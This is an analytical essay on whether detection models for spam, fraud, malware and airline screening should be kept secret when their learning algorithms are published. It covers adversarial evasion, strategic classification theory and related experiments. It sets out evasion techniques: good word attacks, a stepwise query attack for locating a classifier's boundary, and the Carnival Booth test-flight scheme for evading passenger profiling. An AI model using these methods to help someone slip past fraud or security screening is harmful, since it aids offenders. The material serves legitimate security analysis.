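# Why detection models are kept secret when their learning algorithms are published

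## The argument for publishing the algorithm and withholding the model

A detection model is a trained classifier that flags items or people as suspicious. Banks run such models on card payments, mail providers on incoming messages, and antivirus companies on files. Each model is produced by a learning algorithm, a general procedure that turns labelled examples of past cases into a decision rule. The trained model consists of parameters, which are the numbers the algorithm fitted to the examples, and a threshold above which the model raises a flag. Many learning algorithms are published in textbooks and free software libraries. Owners of trained detection models tend to keep them confidential, usually because the people they hope to catch would study the model to find out what to avoid.

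The policy is hardest to maintain when the model has to run on other people's data. The model owner, whoever trained the model and wants it confidential, is looking for a few bad cases among many harmless ones. The data holders are the people and organisations whose messages, files or payments the model has to read, and some of them are the people the owner is looking for. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) puts such needle-in-a-haystack searches in the most complex of its three classes of information flow, because the searcher wants to learn a fact from data that should otherwise stay private. One of its examples of success is the bomb-sniffing dog, which can report that a bag is safe without revealing anything more about the contents. *Safe crime detection* (Trask, 2017) and *Privacy-preserving Surveillance Methods using Homomorphic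 Encryption* (Bowditch, Abramson and colleagues) propose similar software, with the detector encrypted so that the people it searches cannot read it. Most data holders have no wish to be evaders, meaning people who change their behaviour or data so that the model does not flag them.

### A filter with three words

Suppose a mail filter looks for fraudulent payment requests. It gives each "wire" in a message 2.0 points, each "urgent" 1.5 and each "meeting" −1.0, adds up the points, and flags any message whose total exceeds 3. A message with one "wire" and one "urgent" scores 3.5, so the filter flags it. If the sender adds "meeting", the total drops to 2.5 and the message passes with its request for money unchanged.

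This filter is a logistic regression on word counts. In its textbook form, the method converts the total s into a probability, here p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s − 3))), so a total of 3 gives a probability of one half. The original message gets about 62 percent and the padded one about 38 percent. Real filters have worked much like this. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (2020) names SpamAssassin and SpamBayes among those that score mail by its words, though in the scheme it describes, each word counts only once, however often it occurs.

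Someone who has the weights can work out how to get a message past the filter. The flagged message is half a point over the threshold, and each "meeting" lowers the score by a full point, so adding the word once is enough. Because this filter counts repetitions, adding it seven times at the bottom gets even a message that scores 10 through. Someone who knows only that the filter is a logistic regression on word counts knows that words add up to a total score, but not which words matter or how much each one counts.

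Many options lie between those two positions. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017) separates five things an attacker may know about a classifier: the training data, the set of features (the properties of an input that the classifier uses), the learning algorithm, the fitted decision function with its parameters, and any feedback the classifier gives. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) adds any randomness in the decision, and distinguishes whether outsiders may submit queries and what kind of answer they get. An owner deciding what to publish therefore has roughly seven parts to consider.

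| Part | In the word filter | What an evader gets from it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithm | "Logistic regression on word counts" | The form of the rule, without words or weights |
| Source code | The scripts that split messages into words, fit the weights and apply them | Details such as whether "w1re" counts as "wire", plus anything a programmer typed in by hand |
| List of features | "wire", "urgent", "meeting" | Candidates to drop or add; the evader still has to guess which way each one counts |
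| Training data | Past messages, labelled fraudulent or harmless | Enough to fit the weights again |
| Parameters | 2.0, 1.5, −1.0 | What to change, and how far each change moves the total |
| Threshold | 3 | How far the total has to fall |
| Individual outputs | "Flagged", or "3.5" | One point on a known side of the line; many such points trace the line |

An owner cannot decide separately whether to publish the algorithm, the training data and the model, because publishing the first two very nearly publishes the third. Anyone who runs logistic regression on the same labelled messages with the same settings gets the same weights, since with the usual penalty on large weights the fitting problem has a single best answer. A neural network starts from random numbers, so a second run gives different parameters, though it often classifies messages similarly. Security engineers are used to clearly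 separating a system's design from the private data inside it, but *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) points out that machine learning blurs this distinction, because the training data determine how the system behaves.

Protecting the training data can also require withholding the model. *Hacking Smart Machines with Smarter Ones* (2013) describes a "meta-classifier", a second model trained to infer facts about the training set from a finished classifier, and reports successful attacks on an internet traffic classifier and on speech recognition software. It concludes that releasing trained classifiers is unsafe for that reason alone. An agency that trained a detector on case files would therefore have grounds to withhold it even if nobody could use it to evade detection. This argument for secrecy is separate from the one about evasion and does not support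 it.

### What the argument assumes

Written out, the case for open algorithm, closed model needs five claims:

1. The parameters reveal the boundary between what the model flags and what it lets pass.
2. Evaders can cross that boundary cheaply, without giving up what they are doing.
3. The learning algorithm alone does not reveal the boundary.
4. The owner can in fact keep the model from the data holders.
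5. The secrecy is worth its cost to everyone else.

The trade-offs between publishing and withholding the model need weighing only if four separate conditions hold: the parameters are useful to an evader, evasion takes little effort, the algorithm does not already reveal the boundary, and the model does not leak. Any of these can be false while the others are true. Publishing the model does little harm if either of the first two is false, and withholding it does little good if either of the last two is false.

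**The parameters reveal the boundary.** If a model has only three weights, an evader can work out the boundary by reading them. A neural network may have millions, and nobody can read a boundary from those. But an evader with white-box access has the trained model itself, including its parameters, and so can run it privately as often as they like and calculate which changes to an input lower its score fastest. The usual product of this calculation is an adversarial example. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines this as an altered input x′ that lies within a small distance ε of a natural input x and that the model misclassifies.

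About the only way to limit this is to draw fresh randomness for each decision, which Carlini and colleagues accept as a legitimate secret. Suppose the word filter picks a random threshold between 2 and 4 for every message. The padded message, which scores 2.5, is then caught a quarter of the time, but adding "meeting" twice lowers its score to 1.5, which always passes. Randomness helps when moving further from the boundary is hard for the evader, but here each step takes only one more word.

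Spam has long been the clearest example of how little work it can take to evade a detection model. Spammers misspell the words that count against them ("che4p" for "cheap") and add words typical of ordinary mail, which researchers call a good word attack. The survey *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) describes an attack in which adding a single word significantly reduced the accuracy of a naive Bayes filter, a simple word-based method.

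But how easy the attack is depends on the filter, and a designer can sometimes prevent it. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) trains spam filters under the constraint that nothing an attacker adds can lower the score. In the three-word filter, "meeting" would need a weight of zero or more, so adding it could not bring the score below 3.5, and the sender would have to remove or disguise "wire" or "urgent" instead. The defence holds even when the attacker knows exactly which words look best, so the owner could publish the list without making good word attacks possible. However, the filter can no longer treat innocent words as evidence of innocence, so it presumably flags more legitimate messages.

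In other fields, evaders have less freedom to change what the model measures. Biggio and colleagues note that malicious samples must still work after they are changed, and that some features cannot be changed independently of others. Malware, for example, must still be able to infect its target. In the extreme case, a tax score might rise only with undeclared income. The only way to lower it would be to declare the income, so the tax office would benefit from publishing how the score works. Few real detection models are like this. Most score features that only tend to accompany the offence, as "wire" accompanies fraud, and an offender can drop those features.

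Strictly speaking, the algorithm alone does not reveal the boundary, because logistic regression can produce almost any weights depending on the messages it is trained on. However, an evader can also use logistic regression to train a model.

Black-box access means that the evader lacks the model's parameters and can at most submit inputs and see outputs. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses narrower categories. Its black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system, its white-box attacker knows everything, including the training data, and its gray-box attacker is anywhere in between, for example knowing the architecture (the layout of the model) but not the parameters. An evader who has the published algorithm but not the model is therefore a gray-box attacker in NIST's terms. This section uses "black-box" for everyone who lacks the parameters, whatever else they have read,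 because having the parameters is what matters for the policy.

Such an evader has two main routes. One is to train a substitute model that imitates the secret one, work out an evasion against the substitute, and then use it on the secret model. This is called a transfer attack, and it works because inputs that fool one model often fool another, even one of a different type. In the attack with the single added word, the same altered messages also disrupted filters based on logistic regression, decision trees and support vector machines. The evader does not need the owner's data. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), a report on a contest between attackers and defenders of image classifiers, training the substitute on a different dataset drawn from the same distribution gives a good chance of success.

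The other route is a query attack, in which an evader submits inputs to the secret model and learns from its decisions. Against the word filter, the evader would start with "wire" and "urgent", add one candidate word at a time, and note which additions let the message through. Any word that does so must weigh −0.5 or less. The evader never learns that "meeting" weighs exactly −1.0, but doesn't need the exact weight to get a message through.

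The two routes combine well. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) observes that an evader who trains a substitute on their own data depends partly on luck, while one who trains it on the target's answers can raise the success rate with more effort, because the copy improves with more answers. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) shows how little effort this can take. Substitutes trained with 800 queries each produced inputs that a commercial Amazon classifier got wrong 96.19 percent of the time and a Google one 88.94 percent. Both services answered every query the attackers sent. Those rates should not be applied to a fraud department that never tells applicants what its model decided, because it reveals much less.

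The claim faces a harder test when the evader gets no feedback from the model. In an early study from 2005, Lowd and Meek tried good word attacks on two kinds of statistical spam filter. Their passive attacker had no feedback and guessed which words looked legitimate. Half of the spam that each filter had been blocking got through. The guesses were good because everyone with a mailbox has a sample of ordinary mail.

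Whether the algorithm alone reveals the decision boundary depends mostly on who else can collect similar data. Anyone can collect spam, but outsiders have far less to train on when a detector is built from police investigations or a bank's confirmed fraud cases, so the argument for publishing the algorithm is stronger there. It is easy to overrate how much stronger. When Bowditch and colleagues needed a substitute for an agency's secret files on ISIS supporters, they used a public collection of tweets.

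**The owner can keep the model from the data holders.** When the data are sent to the model, this is a matter of ordinary computer security. A mail provider such as Gmail can run its file classifier on its own servers, so the sender of a file never has access to it. When the model has to go to the data, because the holders are unwilling or not allowed to share them, the owner faces what Trask and colleagues call the copy problem, which is that once someone has received information, nothing technical limits what they do with it. If a detector is installed on a million phones, only one user needs the skills to extract it. Encryption may ease this problem, but it requires more computation. Without encryption, an owner who runs the model on the holders' machines has to assume that someone will eventually get white-box access.

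**The benefits of secrecy outweigh its harms.** Because bad cases are rare, most people subject to a hidden detection model are harmless, and often most of the people it flags are too. If one message in 100,000 is fraudulent and the filter wrongly flags one harmless message in a hundred, then ten million messages contain 100 frauds and produce about 100,000 false alarms. A house buyer who writes to the bank about an urgent wire gets the same score of 3.5 as the fraudster and cannot find out why the message never arrived.

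The algorithm is safe to publish because people can learn almost nothing from it about which messages get flagged, but this also makes it nearly useless to the house buyer. Hall and colleagues argue more generally that the untrained model is not enough for analysing how a system behaves, and that concerns such as bias are about the training data and what the model learned from them. Publishing the algorithm usefully lets specialists check the method for mistakes, but it does not let anyone check the decisions. An owner could show the trained model only to an auditor, but the auditor could then misuse it too, so somebody would have to watch the auditor. Trask and colleagues call this the recursive oversight problem.

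### Whether a trained model can serve as a key

Defenders of the policy can point to a respectable precedent in cryptography. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published an article on military cryptography with six rules for a cipher system. The second, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, was that the system must not require secrecy and that the enemy could steal it without causing trouble. The third was that the keys must be easy to change. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, concludes from these two rules that every secret is a possible point of failure, so a system should have few secrets and its users should be able to replace them easily. Claude Shannon later stated the principle as "the enemy knows the system". In 1975 the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder made open design one of their principles for secure software, in a passage that Shostack + Friends'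 *Friday Star Wars* (2005) quotes. They wrote that protection should rest on keys or passwords, so that reviewers can examine the mechanism without endangering it.

Publishing the learning algorithm and withholding the trained model looks like publishing a cipher and keeping the key secret. Security researchers allow something close to this. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* holds that any convincing test of a defence must give the attacker the architecture, the training algorithm and the right to send queries, though the weights may stay hidden. Carlini and colleagues also insist that defenders should not count on keeping the algorithm secret. They say that anything a defender does hide must be easy to replace if it leaks, and that an attacker must not be able to extract any information about it by querying the system.

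A cryptographic key is easy to replace and hard to extract. It is a random number, so a new one takes a fraction of a second to generate, and a leaked key can't be used to predict the next one. A trained model is hard to replace. The owner can retrain it, but an accurate new model has to reflect many of the same facts about fraud as the old one. As long as fraudsters ask for wire transfers, "wire" will score high in every version, so whoever stole the old filter can make a good guess at the new one. The model is even more vulnerable to extraction, because every verdict that reaches an evader gives information about the boundary. An owner can ration or conceal verdicts, but this protects the model by restricting access to it, whereas a cipher's key stays hidden however many messages the enemy intercepts.

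Researchers who wanted to follow Kerckhoffs more exactly have added a real key to the classifier. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) adds a secret block to the system and assumes that the attacker knows the architecture, has the training data and sees every output. In *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020), the key determines how the system scrambles an image before passing it to the model. In *The Taboo Trap* (2018), the key selects which internal signals of a neural network the detector monitors. A vendor could then sell one version to the mass market and another to industry, and an evasion tuned to the first would not work on the second.

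These designs show what the analogy requires, but they meet only part of it. Replacing the key in the image-scrambling scheme means retraining the model. The 2018 design with the secret block did well against known attacks in its own paper's tests, but the paper does not consider an attacker who has the block. Another limit seems to apply whatever the key. A keyed spam filter still has to let ordinary mail through, so spam that resembles ordinary mail closely enough will pass under any key.

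Cryptographers' objections to "security by obscurity" do not necessarily apply to hiding a detection model. Hall and colleagues, who favor openness, concede that hiding how a system works does in a technical sense make it harder to attack, but they object to relying on secrecy as the main protection. They also see a difference in kind between the two fields. A good cipher encrypts just as well after publication, but a detection model may detect less because people start to game any measure once they know that decisions depend on it. Hall and colleagues know of no good analogue to this in security research. Cryptographers can also publish with some confidence because they can often prove an algorithm secure under stated conditions, while according to NIST, the machine learning algorithms in wide use have no comparable proofs.

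A more realistic aim of secrecy is to delay attackers. Biggio and colleagues describe spam filtering and malware detection as an arms race in which the attacker studies the classifier and finds a way around it, and the designer collects the new attacks and retrains. Secrecy is useful if it makes the attacker's half of this cycle slower than the designer's, even if it never stops an evader permanently. Lowd and Meek suspected that regular retraining was the only effective answer to good word attacks. If they were right, a spam filter vulnerable to these attacks needs to stay secret only until its replacement is ready, provided the replacement differs enough that the old evasions stop working.

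## What formal theory says about publishing a classifier

How much an owner gains from secrecy depends on what evaders would do if they knew the rule. Computer scientists have studied this by treating classification as a game in which one player sets a rule and others spend money or effort to change their data in response. Hiding the rule reduces errors in some of these games and causes them in others, and two small examples show why.

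### The owner moves first

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) sets up an early game of this kind between the designer of a spam filter and a spammer. The designer gains from correct decisions and loses from mistakes. The spammer gains when a message gets through but loses something with every change made to it. The spammer therefore looks for the changes that bring the message below the threshold with the smallest total loss, and makes them only if that loss is less than the gain from getting through.

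This limits evasion. Suppose the most efficient change lowers the score by r points per unit of cost, and getting a message past the filter is worth V to the sender. A message more than r × V points over the threshold is not worth disguising. For example, if each added "meeting" lowers the score by one point and costs the sender a tenth of what the message is worth, the sender can profitably disguise only messages up to ten points over the threshold.

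This game assumes that the spammer knows the filter completely, which Dalvi and colleagues call unlikely in practice, and that innocent senders never change anything.

Brückner and Scheffer (2011) and Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2016) used what economists call a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other sees it before replying. The 2016 paper gave the field its name, strategic classification. In its version the owner publishes a classifier f, which gives each person a favourable result (+1) or an unfavourable one (−1). Someone whose true features are x can present features u instead, at a cost c(x, u), and picks whichever u leaves them best off:

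Δ_f(x) = argmax over u of { f(u) − c(x, u) }

A favourable result is worth 2 more than an unfavourable one. People who would otherwise fail therefore change their features if the cheapest successful change costs less than 2, and everyone else stays put. If h(x) is the correct answer for someone with true features x, the strategic error is the share of people the rule gets wrong once they have all responded:

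err(f) = P[ h(x) ≠ f(Δ_f(x)) ]

A strategy-robust rule is one that the owner chose to keep this error low, rather than the error on unaltered data.

### A threshold that works better hidden

Suppose a detection model scores everyone from 0 to 10, the scores are spread evenly, and the offenders are exactly the people who score 6 or more. The model's owner flags anyone with a score of 6 or more. A person loses 1 unit of utility for each point they lower their score and gains 2 units by avoiding a flag.

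If the owner publishes the threshold, an offender at 7.5 moves down by slightly more than 1.5 to get just below 6. Everyone from 6 to 8 can do the same, so half the offenders escape and the error is 0.2.

If the owner hides the threshold, offenders have to guess it. If they guess 5, they aim for just under 5, which only those below 7 can reach, so the offenders from 6 to 7 escape and the error falls to 0.1. If they guess 7, those from 6 to 7 think they are safe and do nothing, while those from 7 to 9 move to just under 7, where the model still flags them, and nobody escapes.

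The owner could also publish a strategy-robust rule that flags everyone who scores 4 or more. An offender at 6 would have to lower their score by more than 2 points to escape, which wouldn't be worth it, so no offender gets away even though they all know the rule. The burden falls on honest people between 4 and 6, who have to lower their scores by up to 2 points or be treated as suspects.

If all the honest people between 4 and 6 change what they do to avoid being flagged, the error is zero. But they may not know that the model exists, or may see no reason to change. The robust rule then wrongly flags all of them, and the error returns to 0.2. If honest people don't react, every published threshold from 4 to 6 has an error of 0.2, because lowering the threshold by one point stops a tenth of the population from escaping but wrongly flags another tenth.

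That exchange is even only because the example assumes, implausibly, that four people in ten are offenders. Offenders are usually rare, and the robust rule would then flag many honest people for each additional offender it caught.

### A threshold that works better published

Suppose a lender scores loan applicants from 0 to 10, with scores spread evenly, and only those who start at 6 or more would repay. Raising a score costs an applicant 1 per point, and a loan is worth 2. The lender expects applicants to raise their scores by up to 2 points, so it accepts only scores of 8 or more.

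If the lender publishes this bar, applicants with scores from 6 to 8 raise them to 8 and get their loans. Those below 6 can't raise theirs that far, so the error is 0.

If the lender hides the bar and applicants believe it is 9, those from 6 to 7 think they can't reach it and don't try to raise their scores. The lender rejects them, although they would have repaid, and the error is 0.1. If applicants believe the bar is 7, those below 7 who raise their scores stop at 7, and those from 7 to 8 leave theirs alone. The lender rejects both groups, including every qualified applicant from 6 to 8, so the error is 0.2. Secrecy causes these errors because the lender set the bar on the assumption that applicants would know it.

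Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, call such a lender an "optimistic firm": it uses a strategy-robust rule, keeps the rule private, and trusts that the robustness will still protect it. If f is the real rule and f̂ (read "f-hat") is the rule people believe in, the price of opacity is

err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

where err(f, f̂) is the error when the owner applies f and people respond to f̂. In the loan example the price is 0.1 or 0.2, depending on the guess.

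A small misunderstanding of the rule can change the results of many people. Ghalme and colleagues define two groups. The disagreement set contains everyone on whom the real and believed rules differ before anybody moves. The enlargement set contains everyone whose final result changes because they responded to the believed rule instead of the real one. Suppose applicants believe the bar is 7.9 when it is 8. The disagreement set runs from 7.9 to 8 and contains one applicant in a hundred. The enlargement set still runs from 6 to 8 and contains one in five, because everyone who stretched stopped at 7.9. If applicants believed the bar was 8.1, the enlargement set would contain only the one in a hundred between 6 and 6.1.

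The twentyfold increase depends on applicants treating their best guess as a fact. Anyone who added a safety margin of 0.2 would have got the loan.

Hiding the rule can turn a pass into a fail but not a fail into a pass, because people who know the rule already make every change worth making. Everyone in the enlargement set therefore fails the hidden rule but would pass if it were published. So the price of opacity is the share of people in the set who deserve to pass (Q) minus the share who don't (U).

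From this follows the paper's sufficient condition for a positive price. The undeserving people in the set are all people whom the published rule would wrongly let through, so U can't be larger than the published rule's error. If the whole set, Q + U, is more than twice that error, Q has to be larger than U:

P(enlargement set) > 2 × err(f, f)

A published rule that gets 3 percent of applicants wrong is therefore better than the same rule kept hidden if hiding it would change more than 6 percent of the results. The paper splits err(f, f) into the error of the best possible rule and ε₁, the extra error from learning on a limited sample.

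The price is negative when U is larger than Q. Ghalme and colleagues produced such a case with scores drawn from two overlapping bell curves, and the price stayed negative even as people's estimates of the rule improved. In the detection example with its line at 6, the same subtraction also gives a negative number, because everyone whose result changes is an offender. It gives −0.1 if offenders guess 5 and −0.2 if they guess 7, although that line is not strategy-robust.

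In simulations, hiding the rule often reduced accuracy substantially. When scores followed a single bell curve, the loss was about 50 percentage points when each person had seen only a few past decisions. It levelled off at around 30 points after about 100 decisions, although people's estimates of the rule were already close to perfect after about 30. Another experiment used 20,222 loan records from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending site, with six features that applicants could plausibly change, such as their available credit. Hiding the rule reduced accuracy by about 9 percentage points when applicants had few examples to learn from, and still by about 4 when they had 4,096. With few examples, about half of the creditworthy applicants who would have been accepted under the published rule were rejected when it was hidden.

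Prosper's records also showed who knew whom, so the researchers could simulate what each applicant would learn from friends and friends of friends. In the simulation, one applicant would have got a loan with her true features, but all but one of her contacts had been refused, so she misjudged the rule, changed her features and lost the loan. People with few contacts generally did worse, a harm of secrecy that the average error doesn't show. The researchers assumed that applicants would respond according to the formula, and they used the site's own risk scores as the "correct" answers. The field experiment in Kenya, described in a later section, tested disclosure on real people.

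### Which example fits criminal detection

Criminal detection is mostly like the first example, because most of the people who react to the model are offenders. Ordinary bank customers don't rearrange their payments to avoid being flagged, and few could say what a fraud model measures. If only offenders respond, the enlargement set contains only offenders, and hiding the rule can't increase the error. Ghalme and colleagues' case for transparency therefore applies to fraud detection only to the extent that honest customers also adjust their behaviour.

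Some legitimate senders, such as companies with newsletters, rewrite their messages to get past spam filters. Like the loan applicants, they are willing to make an effort, and they fail if they misjudge what the filter will accept. A spam filter receives mail from both kinds of sender.

Whether to publish a classifier also depends on which mistakes its owner cares about. In *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2024) model rules with a single threshold, where people share a set of probabilities over the possible thresholds. They prove that saying nothing about the rule never lets more undeserving people pass than publishing it does, and that publishing it never rejects more deserving people than any other truthful disclosure. An agency that worries only about missed offenders thus has a reason to hide its threshold, while one that worries only about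 flagging innocent people has a reason to publish it. The proof assumes that the threshold is fixed and that the effort of changing oneself to pass rises in proportion to the size of the change. It doesn't cover leaks or retraining.

### Publishing part of the rule

An owner can also describe the classifier truthfully but incompletely. In the model of Cohen and colleagues, the owner names a set of possible rules that includes the real one, as when a technology company announces that its interviews will cover lists and binary trees.

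In one example, a deserving person starts with a score of 0.4 and an undeserving person starts at 0. Passing is worth 1 to each of them, and each point they add to their score takes away 1. The passing score is 0.5, but unless the owner publishes it, they think there is a 20 percent chance that it is 0.1, a 10 percent chance that it is 0.5, and a 70 percent chance that it is 0.7. The undeserving person passes in either case. They add 0.5 to their score if the passing score is published, and 0.7 if it is secret, which is enough to pass even at the highest of the three values.

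But suppose the owner truthfully rules out 0.7. A bar at 0.1 is now twice as likely as one at 0.5, so the undeserving person's best choice is to stop at 0.1, and they fail. The deserving person needs only another 0.1 to be certain of passing, so they add it. Partial disclosure therefore classifies both people correctly, while publishing everything or nothing lets the undeserving person pass.

Finding the best set to announce is NP-hard if people's beliefs can take any form, so there is no known method that is fast in every case. If people think all the candidates are equally likely, finding the best set takes time proportional to the cube of the number of candidates. A more practical obstacle is that the owner has to know what people believe, and an agency rarely knows that about the people it is looking for.

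*Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) avoids the need for beliefs by assuming that people are cautious and change their features only if the change would satisfy every rule the owner has named. In the detection example, the owner could announce that the line is somewhere between 4 and 6, and then use 6. A cautious offender would have to get below 4, which is too large a change to be worthwhile, so no offender escapes and the model flags no honest person.

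This works only on cautious offenders. An offender who is willing to gamble, and thinks the line is equally likely to be at 4 or 6, would move by up to 1 for an even chance of escape, so those between 6 and 7 would get through. An offender might also infer from the owner's choice of announcement that the line is probably at 6.

Hikri and Rosenfeld prove that, when people are cautious, hiding only the threshold has the same effect as making changes harder. It can stop people from gaming the rule, but can't make the rule more accurate than it would be if nobody tried to game it. Being vague about the weights can, because someone who has to satisfy several possible rules faces a boundary with corners, even if each rule is a straight line, and that boundary can fit the data better than any single line. On artificial data made to have this shape, one published rule got 88.4 percent of cases right,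 two candidates 94.5 percent and three 99.2 percent. In another simulation, however, the average effort deserving people needed to make sure they passed first fell as the number of candidates grew, and then rose.

A third option is to publish the possible rules and their probabilities, but not which rule will be used for each decision. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) credits Braverman and Garg (2020) with first drawing attention to randomness in these games. In *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, Geary and Gouk (2025) consider an owner who announces a mixture of rules and draws one afresh for each decision. Suppose the detection model flags scores of 4 or higher half of the time and 6 or higher the other half. Offenders with scores between 7 and 8 would have escaped a published threshold of 6, but an even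 chance of escape is not worth the changes they would have to make. Those between 6 and 7 still try, and half of them succeed.

The table compares these policies in the detection example, assuming that honest people don't react. The figures are shares of the whole population.

| What the owner does | Offenders who escape | Honest people flagged | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes a line at 6 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
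| Publishes a line at 4 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Hides a line at 6; offenders guess 5 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Announces "between 4 and 6" and uses 6; offenders are cautious | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Announces "between 4 and 6" and uses 6; offenders gamble on even odds | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Publishes a coin toss between 4 and 6 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The coin toss does better than any single published line but worse than the hidden lines. Geary and Gouk found a similar advantage on real data with simulated gaming. A published mixture of two decision trees was more accurate than the best single published tree by up to 0.13 on credit card fraud, 0.08 on consumer credit and 0.15 on house data. The advantage disappeared when gaming was very easy or very hard. A random rule also treats identical people differently, and the public has to trust the owner to toss the coin.

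### Learning a hidden rule from outside

Secrecy helped in the detection example because offenders guessed wrong. They can guess better with a query attack. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) worked out how many queries such an attack needs. Their attacker knows which features the classifier uses, has one item that it flags and one that it passes, and can submit any other item to see whether it is flagged. As with the word filter, the attacker only needs to find a small change that gets an item through.

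For a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features as the word filter does, and features that can take any value, the attack goes like this:

1. Start with the flagged item and change its features one at a time to match the harmless item, until the verdict flips. The last feature changed must have some weight, and the direction of the change reveals its sign.
2. Adjust that feature by repeated halving until the item sits almost exactly on the boundary.
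3. Measure how far each of the other features has to move before the verdict flips. The shorter the distance, the larger the weight.
4. Go back to the item the attacker actually wants to send, and change only the feature that moves the score most for its cost.

Each query can halve the range in which a threshold might lie, so ten queries are enough to locate a threshold on a scale from 0 to 10 to within 0.01. Keeping the model secret would therefore hardly hinder offenders in the detection example who could test it ten times. With 1,000 features and perhaps 20 queries for each, the attack would take about 20,000 queries.

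Features that are either present or absent are harder, because they have no range of values to halve. Lowd and Meek prove that deciding whether such a feature can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete. But the attacker doesn't need to decide this to find an evasion. If all changes count equally, the attacker can find one with at most twice as many changes as the minimum, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the number of features. The attacker starts from an item that passes and makes it more like the one they want to send, by undoing one difference at a time or replacing two with one, as long as the item still passes.

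Some classifiers resist this kind of attack. If a filter lets through only two exact messages and the attacker knows one of them, finding the other takes luck or an exhaustive search. But few owners could use a filter that strict. They can more realistically protect a classifier by breaking one of the attack's assumptions: that the attacker can query freely, that the attacker sees every verdict, and that the rule stays the same throughout.

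People can also learn a rule without deliberately testing it, by telling each other their results. Geary and Gouk simulated this, with 5 percent of the reports wrong. On the credit card fraud data, a hidden decision tree at first did as well as the published mixture or better, but it lost this advantage within 100 reports. The mixture kept its accuracy because someone who knows both trees still can't predict which one will be drawn next.

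Keeping a classifier secret can make it harder for its owner to learn. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies an owner who revises the classifier as people arrive one by one. When the current classifier is public, people who can't pass it have no reason to change their features, so the owner sees their true ones. When people know only past classifiers, they may change their features to suit an outdated one, and the owner can't tell what their original features were.

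In the worst case, this multiplies the owner's mistakes by roughly k or by 1/(1 − γ), depending on the circumstances. k is the largest number of different starting points that can end up looking the same, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher the longer people remember old rules. With γ at 0.9, the second factor is ten. The worst case is that people arrive in the most damaging order. In the model, a perfect rule exists and old rules become public. Most owners of detection models don't publish their old models either, so the result is a weaker argument against secrecy for them than for a university that publishes last year's admission cutoffs.

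Some detection models judge people instead of messages or files, and nobody can submit a person thousands of times. In 2002 Samidh Chakrabarti and Aaron Strauss of MIT argued in *Carnival Booth* that a few tests may be enough to evade one. They analysed CAPS, which used a secret profile to select airline passengers in the United States for closer inspection. In their scheme, a terrorist cell first sends its members on ordinary flights unarmed. It keeps anyone who is selected out of the attack and gives the weapon to someone who has flown several times without being selected.

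Suppose the profile flags each member of a cell with a probability of 60 percent, independently of the others. An attacker chosen without test flights would face a 60 percent chance of inspection. But a cell of five can use test flights to find a member the profile misses, unless it flags all five, which has a probability of 0.6⁵, or about 8 percent. Inspecting 8 percent of all passengers at random would stop the attack about as often, and test flights would not help the cell evade it. Chakrabarti and Strauss concluded that CAPS was less secure than random searches.

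This calculation assumes that each member's chance of being flagged is independent of the others', which favours the cell. If the members share the traits that the profile looks for, all of them may be flagged, leaving nobody to choose. The scheme also needs a profile that stays the same between flights, and a flag that passengers notice and that does them no lasting harm. Other detection models often don't meet these conditions. A fraudster loses the card if the bank blocks it after a suspicious test payment, and a sender can't tell whether a message was flagged if the filter alerts only an agency's own analysts.

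## Laboratory measurements of what an evader gains from each disclosure

Researchers can measure how much a disclosure helps an evader by running an evasion several times, giving the evader more information each time, and counting how many items the detector still catches. In an early experiment of this kind, Biggio, Corona and colleagues compared two attackers trying to get malicious PDF files past a classifier (*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, 2017, first published in 2013). One attacker had the trained classifier. The other knew the classifier's type and the features it used, but had neither the trained model nor its training data, and had to train a substitute on other files. Publishing the algorithm but keeping the model secret would leave an evader in nearly the second attacker's position, except that the owner need not publish the features. Both attackers could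 only add content to a file, because removing content wasn't feasible.

According to the summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020), the attacker without the model trained a substitute on a dataset a fifth the size of the original training set. Both attackers were highly successful against support vector machines, a common type of classifier, in some cases with only five changes to a file. Attacks on neural networks had little success unless the attacker also made the file resemble typical harmless ones. With that addition, the attacker who had the model was highly successful.

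Making a malicious PDF resemble harmless ones helps the attacker because a classifier's scores are almost arbitrary for files unlike anything in its training data. A substitute model's scores for such files are a poor guide to the real model's. The two models are more likely to agree on files that resemble most harmless ones. To create such files, an attacker needs a collection of ordinary PDFs, which is easy to get.

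In 2014 Šrndić and Laskov tested attacks on PDFrate, an online scanner for PDF malware, treating knowledge of the features, the training data and the classifier as separate disclosures. Researchers have since turned to neural networks, and some now check whether an altered item is still harmful. They still include an attacker who knows everything about the system, mostly as a benchmark. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), a study of Android malware, describes such complete knowledge as unlikely in practice but useful as an upper bound on the damage.

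### Features and training data

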